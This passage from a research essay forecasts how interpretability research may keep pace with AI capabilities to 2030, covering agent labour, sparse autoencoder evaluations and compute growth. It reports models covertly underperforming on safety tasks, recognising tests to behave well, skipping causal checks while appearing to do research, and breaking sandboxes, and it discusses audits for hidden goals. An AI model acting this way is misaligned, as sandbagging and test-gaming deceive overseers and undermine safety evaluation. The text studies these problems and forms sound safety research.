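In the production function, L becomes effective labour, which is human researchers plus the work of agents in human equivalents. Compute then has two uses, experiments and agents. In the invented field, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, three times as many researchers and 100 times as much compute raised research effort 5.8-fold. If the field spent half that compute on agents, and they doubled its effective labour, effort would grow 10.7-fold. Halving the compute for experiments would reduce effort only slightly, because labour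 was the scarce input. The main difficulty is estimating whether agents would double the labour or add only a few percent.

### How much work agents do in the labs

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of task. Two of the rates below come from a Russian summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

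| Task | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

Interpretability mostly involves analysing experiments and building the systems to run them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, though both categories are broader than interpretability.

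Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to give the agents. People also still direct much of the agents' work. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

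Agent use is growing quickly. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Between May and October, daily agent running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

Most research ideas still come from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

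### From faster work to faster progress

An hour of agent work doesn't necessarily save an hour of human work. In an early 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a February update, METR (2026) thought it likely that developers now gain more from AI, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. People who run several agents at once can't reliably report how long each task took.

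In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about AI's effects on the speed and value of people's work, because the two can differ when people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tries to infer the gain in research output from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output.

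Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If coding and other work combine in the multiplied form, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If the two work only in fixed proportions, output can at most double, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only spend twice as long on everything else. They would then have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold rise is evidence against fixed proportions, unless the extra code is less useful.

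It may well be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's post wrote that cheaper code lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Even a 2.8-fold rise in effective labour would speed up progress only 1.7-fold if the elasticity of progress to labour is 0.5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at progress more directly. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the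 cause.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

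Employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from informal polls and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A forecaster who multiplied headcount by 12 would be wrongly assuming that it does.

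Agents can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so differences in coding ability don't affect the score. Each attempt can use up to 40 H100-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) to reach the same score as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

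The compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, a rate that would make it 16 times as large after a year. Measured by final performance on the same tasks, models have improved no faster than before, doubling every 14.6 months, or 1.8-fold a year. The faster trend is too uncertain to extrapolate to 2030, because another measure of the same runs gives a much slower rate.

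### Agents that do interpretability

None of these figures is specific to interpretability. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They asked agents to explain circuits, which are sets of model components that carry out a particular task. Software can already find many circuits by removing connections and testing whether the behaviour persists, but people still do most of the explaining.

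Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, on 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, so they knew the role of each of the 163 components. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. They also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which learned the skill through ordinary training.

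| Model running HyVE | Component roles correct | Circuit's task correct | Code that ran without error | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive given that always picking the most common of the five role categories would have scored 44%. Gemini had the best score for describing the built circuits' tasks but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it treated a signal that accompanied the answer as its cause. One circuit is weak evidence, but it suggests that success on artificial models may not carry over to real ones.

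The agents' first guesses usually fitted what they had observed, but the agents failed more often when testing those guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code crashed. Claude designed weaker tests, though its code nearly always ran.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the circuits' tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model it was meant to study. Someone grading only the final answers would have credited it with interpretability research it hadn't done.

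Replicating published findings has a similar problem, because an agent may remember the answer from its training data. Khan and colleagues left out a famous circuit for this reason. Other researchers have built agents that check a paper's claims against its code and data, which is harder to do from memory.

Agents can also improve on the one-shot feature labels described earlier. Those labels often give the right general topic but miss the exact condition that activates the feature, such as a certain sentence structure. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can find such conditions by repeatedly revising a label and testing it on new examples. This process takes several model calls per feature, may not converge, and works less well for abstract features.

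Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so crashed code is probably a smaller problem now. But an agent that codes better may still skip the causal test when an untested answer would look just as good.

### Which tasks have a checkable answer?

An agent can retry a task until it passes a test, and developers can train agents on tasks that software can grade. Interpretability has some tasks of this kind, but its most important questions often have no known answer to check results against.

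| Task | How to check the result |
|---|---|
| Speeding up dictionary training | Compare reconstruction error and run time |
| Labelling a feature | Predict where it activates in new text |
| Finding a circuit | Remove everything else and see whether the behaviour survives |
| Explaining a circuit | Change a component and compare the effect with the prediction |
| Finding a flaw that researchers planted in a model | Compare with the known answer |
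| Declaring a real model free of hidden goals | No direct check |
| Choosing what to study | Expert judgement, or wait for results |

A checkable task can still be hard. In Anthropic's experiment with natural language autoencoders, the AI auditors usually missed the planted motivation, but researchers could measure the success rate and try to raise it. Nobody can calculate a success rate for real audits without knowing which models have hidden goals.

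*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on the last row. It compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among humans and 50% from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so the model may be barely better than chance.

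Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal fits this pattern, because the benchmark supplies the research problem and a score to aim for. For now, a forecaster has more reason to count agents as workers who run and improve experiments than as senior researchers who decide which experiments matter.

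### Converting agent spending into researcher-years

Suppose the hypothetical field of 250 researchers spends $45 million a year on agents. That is $180,000 per researcher, or $800 per working day, which is a third of the median at OpenAI.

Converting dollars into agent time requires a price per agent-workday. Dividing OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day by 5.7 agent-workdays gives about $420, but this is too low if the 5.7 is an average, because average spending is well above the median. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for such skewed data, the median and the 90th percentile imply an average of about $11,000 a day, or about $2,000 per agent-workday. At that price, $45 million buys 22,500 agent-workdays, or 100 agent-years of 225 workdays each.

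The next step is the discount. Let H be the number of human researchers and A the number of agent-years. Let s be the share of work the agents complete, v the value of that work compared with a researcher's, and c the human time needed to check each agent-year, including the failures. Effective labour is then

H + A·(s·v − c)

This assumes that an agent attempts as much work in an hour as a person does. The completion rates below are OpenAI's rate for writing code that runs models, a value between its rates for shorter and longer tasks, and its rate for monitoring training runs. The values of v and c are assumptions.

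| | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-years bought | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of work completed (s) | 25% | 40% | 79% |
| Relative value of completed work (v) | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Checking time per agent-year (c) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Effective researcher-years added | 0 | 10 | 58 |

In the central case the total discount is 90%, so each agent-year adds 0.10 researcher-years, and the agents raise the field's effective labour from 250 to 260. A survey of 101 research staff in OpenAI's November report provides a rough check on this discount. The median respondent would give up as much as 40% of their team for three months to keep its agents. That implies that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents add two thirds of a researcher per person. Each OpenAI researcher uses 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, or about nine agent-years a year, so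 each agent-year adds about 0.07 researcher-years, close to the central case.

The discount may need to be larger for safety work, because OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety tasks without saying so. If this lowered the completion rate from 40% to 25%, for example, the central estimate would fall from 10 to 2.5.

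At list prices, an effective researcher-year from agents costs $4.5 million in the central case and about $780,000 in the optimistic one, compared with $250,000 for an employee. The agent figures are averages for heavy use. A researcher's first hour of agent help each day is probably worth much more than the fortieth, so a field that used agents sparingly would get more for its money. AI companies also pay only the cost of running their own models, rather than list prices. A field can also buy agents immediately, even when it lacks the senior people to supervise new staff.

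The time researchers need to check agents' work limits this growth. If every agent-year takes a tenth of a researcher-year to check, 250 people can check at most 2,500 agent-years, which would take all their time. Effective labour at that point is H·s·v/c, or 500 in the central case. Agents could therefore at most double the field's labour, at a cost of $1.1 billion. Halving the checking time would double the limit, so tools that verify agents' work could matter more to interpretability than cheaper agents.

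### Do agents help interpretability keep up?

Capabilities researchers use the same agents. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was in capabilities, so interpretability gains on capabilities only if agents speed it up by more than that.

There is a good argument that AI research agents could speed up interpretability research. Extra labour helps most where compute is plentiful, and researchers working on small open models often have more compute than they can use. In a CES production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between compute and labour, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if the two inputs start out equal. If the field has 100 times as much compute relative to labour, research effort rises by 98%. Agents might also take over reading attribution graphs. The argument is weaker for frontier models, where interpretability experiments also need scarce compute.

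Agents can check their work more easily in capabilities research than in interpretability, because they can use benchmarks to test whether a change worked. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that Anthropic's benchmark index, which METR used to measure the acceleration, covers tasks that are easy to verify. An interpretability agent can optimise reconstruction error in the same way, but lower error may not improve anyone's understanding of the model. OpenAI writes that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

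The other factor is how labs divide their compute. If a lab gave every researcher the same agent budget and agents were equally useful to all of them, the ratio of effective labour between the two fields would stay the same. To shift the ratio towards interpretability, the lab would have to give interpretability researchers larger agent budgets. OpenAI has moved some labour in this direction. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as it hired people and existing staff changed what they worked on.

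Compute freed by restricting capabilities work doesn't automatically go to safety. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the compute allocated to training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to work on other models. This shows that a lab can redirect compute within days, so interpretability's share of agent time depends largely on management's priorities. A forecaster should state that share as an explicit assumption instead of deriving it from headcount.

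## How well past inputs predicted results

The record since 2023 is a test of input-based forecasting because the inputs grew very fast. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published dictionaries for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Seven months later, Anthropic had a dictionary with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and within about three years Goodfire had trained one on a trillion-parameter model. The field grew from perhaps 50 full-time positions to a few hundred, although the counts use different definitions.

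Not every input kept growing. For example, the widest dictionary in this record still dates from May 2024. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features in total, and the widest dictionaries in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 have about a million each. Labs have put more of their effort into covering more layers and models.

Reconstruction improved very predictably with training compute. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 held over a 10,000-fold range. But better reconstruction only matters if it makes dictionaries more useful, and the evidence about that is much less encouraging.

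### Dictionaries against simple probes

To test usefulness, researchers need a task they can score without referring to features, and a simpler method for comparison. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published notes on a test that involved detecting when a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Their simpler method was a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

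The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, phrases meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a harmful request and asked for its word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

On these unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

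The SAEs discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well on average and still lose information that a particular task needs.

The SAEs did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. Correcting such differences also improved the data for the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

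A single task might be a bad fit for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as recognising front-page headlines and happy tweets. They simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then added probes on SAE features to the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

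Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two classes as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. They also tried eight datasets in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as prompts in another language. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes on these.

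The width of the SAE made relatively little difference to the probes, even though the widest SAEs, with a million features, took at least 60 times as much compute to train as the narrowest, with 16,000.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern of promising results for SAEs that disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. A forecaster who measures progress by counting positive papers may include some results like these.

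Both studies tested whether SAEs could detect a concept that researchers had already chosen and labelled, the task linear probes are best at. They provide less evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Do better scores mean better dictionaries?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* whether the usual measures of SAE quality track more practical ones. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The rankings often differed. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at several nested levels, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but led on five of the eight measures.

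One of these measures is absorption, in which a general feature develops unpredictable gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S might miss 5% of them because other features cover those words instead. Another measure tests whether switching off a few SAE features removes the bias from a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender.

Karvonen and colleagues also varied the width of the SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 features while keeping the amount of training text the same, so the widest SAEs took 16 times as much compute to train as the narrowest. The table shows the effect on four measures, along with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding on probes.

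| Measure | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better |
| Accuracy of feature labels | Generally better |
| Absorption | Worse for most designs, slightly worse for Matryoshka |
| Removing a bias by switching off features | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |
| Detecting concepts with a probe on SAE features | Little difference |

Some of these measures are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's evaluations, which Chanin had helped to develop. At some settings, scores on two of them fell as an SAE trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. One of the two is the bias-removal test, which weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, although they also led on absorption.

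Small improvements are especially hard to detect. When Chanin compared four similar variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A version of the 113-dataset probing test was the most reliable of the practical measures.

Artificial data allows a more direct check because researchers know which features it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in such data. The same SAEs might do better or worse on a real model, where nobody can calculate this figure.

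### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how SAEs work. After the harmful-prompt test, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give SAE research lower priority. The test alone wouldn't have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they still considered them useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

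By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues thought the team's progress in 2024 had been much slower than it could have been, because they had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. They could show that a new design had a lower error, but they didn't know what that meant in practice or how low the error had to be. They now recommend measuring progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal.

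Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of dictionaries, after it had lowered its expectations. In the technical paper, it describes itself as "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in using dictionaries to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour. Tracking only the resources going into dictionaries would not have revealed this change of mind.

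### Where looking inside a model helped

Dictionaries have a better record when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku provide some of the best examples. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were already active before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with a different word. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. A linear probe could have confirmed that the model plans ahead, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

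Google DeepMind has reproduced, on a small Gemma 3 model, Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders give simpler attribution graphs than single-layer transcoders. This makes the method less likely to depend on something peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't raise the share of prompts that the graphs explain satisfactorily, which was about a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Nanda and colleagues also point to an exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams of other researchers to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and experimented with prompts, so the exercise is stronger evidence that access helps than that SAEs do.

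Interpretability has also affected Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate is uncertain, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test and may have had other effects.

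Lindsey's team used steering, which needs very little compute. Researchers can find a steering direction by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. SAE features did no better in this case, despite the much larger investment in them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for simple methods and objective tests.

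Anthropic has since made this kind of analysis a regular part of its audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, it measured the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and tried suppressing it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, with features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". All Things How reports that suppressing awareness of testing increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

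The most recent releases show how hard it is to turn this into a measure of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to the model's internals, in the part that examines how far readers can rely on the alignment assessment. In the same document, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

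Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It compensates with interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

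Output has grown quickly since 2025 if it is measured by the number of audits that use interpretability. It is much less clear whether audits can now make people more confident that a model is safe, because the models have also become harder to test.

### Steady progress or step changes?

Some outputs change smoothly with compute, but others have depended on a new idea, such as the Matryoshka design by three researchers, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda. By the formula for SAE training, an ordinary SAE of the largest size that Karvonen and colleagues trained for *SAEBench* takes about half an H100-hour, or $1, once the activations are available. A small team can therefore test many such ideas without a large budget.

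New methods have also produced larger gains on practical tasks. In the secret-word and planted-motivation tests described earlier, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders succeeded several times as often as older interpretability tools. A forecast based on the compute used for dictionary learning would not have predicted either result.

The case for expecting more step changes is that important discoveries are hard to plan. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science may produce more of the rare, very large successes, and their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

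The field may also fail to notice progress towards a breakthrough. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals favours work that wins those comparisons over work that improves understanding. If so, understanding could build up for years without raising interpretability's scores, and a later jump in usefulness would look sudden despite the steady work behind it.

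The case for steady extrapolation is that many apparent jumps shrink on closer inspection. SAEs looked like a breakthrough in 2023, but Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw their advantages disappear against better baselines. Researchers have had less time to test the newer methods this way, and natural language autoencoders still produce false claims. Another commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post thought that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

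The record can give a rough idea of how often new methods arrive. If we count dictionaries, attribution graphs and models that describe activations in words, there were three new methods in three years. If such methods arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every five years to three a year. Even at the lowest rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2030 is 56%. These estimates are biased upward because they start from methods picked with hindsight, and they don't measure how useful the next method would be.

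A forecaster can rely mostly on steady extrapolation to predict reconstruction, at least within the range of compute that labs have tested. Forecasts of success at finding hidden goals should give step changes at least as much weight as steady extrapolation, because the largest measured gains came from new methods. A forecast for 2030 should therefore include one scenario in which today's methods improve gradually and another in which a better method replaces them.

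### Why the record can't fix an elasticity

An elasticity depends on the output chosen. For most SAE designs, the elasticity of quality with respect to width is positive for reconstruction, close to zero for probing and negative for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining their measures into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary. A forecaster who combined them could get almost any elasticity by changing the weights.

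The field has also changed its measures. Researchers mostly reported reconstruction in 2023 and 2024, adopted a wider set of benchmarks in 2025, and learned in 2026 that some of those benchmarks were misleading. Meanwhile, the largest teams turned to audits and other practical tasks. No data series measures the same useful output from 2023 to 2026.

Even with a perfect choice of measure, there would be too few data points. Suppose a field's inputs doubled every year from 2023 to 2026, and someone measured its output once a year with a typical error of about 30%. The elasticity is the slope of a line fitted to those four points, with inputs and output both on logarithmic scales. If the estimate were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.3. The data would be consistent with inputs having no effect, or with output growing faster than inputs. With eight yearly measurements,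 the interval would narrow to between about 0.3 and 0.7.

That calculation assumes a single input. But staff, funding and compute all rose over the same few years, so it's impossible to tell from the data which one produced a result. The models under study also improved, which made some methods work better and some tests harder to trust. Results also lag behind inputs by an unknown amount. The attribution graphs of 2025 built on dictionary research from 2023 and 2024, so a forecaster who matched each year's results with the same year's spending would credit the graphs to the wrong inputs.

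Researchers could improve the record now by running every major method since 2023 on the same set of models with planted goals, with the same time limit and access. This would produce a consistent series for one useful output. Estimating an elasticity from it would still require separate records of the people and compute that went into each method, which labs rarely publish.

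## Whether the inputs keep pace with capabilities to 2030

Past results don't reliably show how much progress a given amount of input produces, so a forecast for 2030 has to start with the compute and labour interpretability would need to keep up with the models. That requirement depends on what counts as keeping up, and a forecaster can compare it with what the field is likely to have.

Interpretability keeps pace on cost if developers can afford a dictionary of the same relative size for each new frontier model. It keeps pace on coverage if dictionaries capture the same share of each model's features, even as models represent more features. It keeps pace on time if researchers finish analysing a model before a better one replaces it. A lab could meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, it could train a dictionary for every model, but each dictionary could miss a larger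 share of features than the last.

### How fast the frontier is moving

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has most of the growth rates a forecaster needs. The last column below is based on each rate holding from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 625× |
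| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 150× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 39× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 4.9× |

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year for the growth in training compute, which compounds to between 256 and about 1,300 times over four years. Growth may also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them makes little economic sense. If nothing replaced that contribution, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

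The top labs have also been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI argues that once these labs hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Speeding up production would be hard, because yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. In a slower scenario, training compute might therefore grow fivefold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in each year from 2028 to 2030, or about 78-fold in total.

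Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Interpretability has no comparable index, so the forecast below compares workloads and budgets instead.

### The cost of a dictionary for every model

If training dictionaries takes 1% as much compute as training the model, a little less than a full set of SAEs takes for Gemma 2 9B, and that ratio holds, dictionary compute will grow only as fast as training compute. Final training runs take only about a tenth of a large lab's research compute, so the dictionaries would take about 0.1% of it, less than the 0.2% to 2% suggested earlier as interpretability's share. If the ratio instead doubled every year, it would reach 16% in four years, and the dictionaries would take about 1.6% of research compute, most of even a 2% allocation.

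Outside groups' budgets don't rise with the labs' training budgets. Each year, a dictionary of the same relative size needs 5 times as much compute as the year before, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much. The cost therefore rises 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's figure for training costs, and 127-fold in four years. Nobody publishes a growth rate for outside groups' budgets. If they grow by 26% a year, in line with the number of researchers, they will be 2.5 times as large by 2030, and the ratio of cost to budget will have risen 50-fold. If they grow by 50% a year, the ratio will have risen 25-fold.

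For example, the largest training run that Epoch lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training dictionaries with 1% of that compute would take about 2.8 million H100-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A group with a compute budget of $1 million could pay for 18% of that. After four years of growth at these rates, the equivalent dictionaries would cost about $700 million, and the group's budget would have grown to $2.5 million, enough to pay for 0.4%.

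This result is very sensitive to how fast frontier training grows. In the slower scenario, the gap widens only about sixfold.

Outside groups can also study cheaper models, since some open-weight models take far less compute to train. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At a ratio of 1%, dictionaries for Kimi K2 would cost about $33,000, about 170 times less than for Grok 4. That saving is larger than the 50-fold gap, but a group can make it only once. If training compute for open models also grows fivefold a year, their dictionaries will eventually become unaffordable too.

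### Holding coverage constant

A dictionary of the same relative size may capture less of a larger model. This estimate of what constant coverage would take assumes that a developer splits the 625-fold growth in training compute evenly between parameters and training text, so each grows 25-fold by 2030. It also assumes that depth and dimension each grow about 2.9-fold and that pretraining keeps a constant share of training compute. The formula for SAE training then gives the following results for a lab that starts at 1%.

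| Growth in dictionary width per layer | Compute ratio, end of 2030 | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9-fold (same expansion factor) | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 25-fold, with text growing as width to the power of 0.65 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 25-fold, with text growing in line with width | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 116-fold, with text growing in line with width | 184% | 18% |

The 25-fold rows follow from the earlier rule about rare concepts, under which width grows in line with the model's training text. The last row assumes that width must grow 30-fold for each tenfold increase in parameters, the steepest case considered earlier. For a dense CLT, each ratio would be about 2.9 times higher.

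The 8.5% row is a reasonable central case if rare concepts matter. In that row, the ratio grows by about 71% a year. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from that case.

| Assumption | Range | Compute ratio, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4 to 6 times a year | 6.3% to 11% |
| Compute ratio today | 0.2% to 3.5% | 1.7% to 30% |
| Extra width needed | 2.9-fold to 116-fold | 0.12% to 184% |

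The answer depends most on the width needed, which nobody has measured. Uncertainty about the width changes the answer by a factor of more than 1,500, while uncertainty about training compute changes it by a factor of less than two.

Holding coverage constant would also keep it low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would put coverage at about 3%. Only about 12 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for that model were live, so the figure is closer to 1%. A dictionary with a billion live features would have about 83 times as many and take roughly 1,500 to 7,000 times as much compute, depending on how much text the extra width requires.

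### Finishing before the next model

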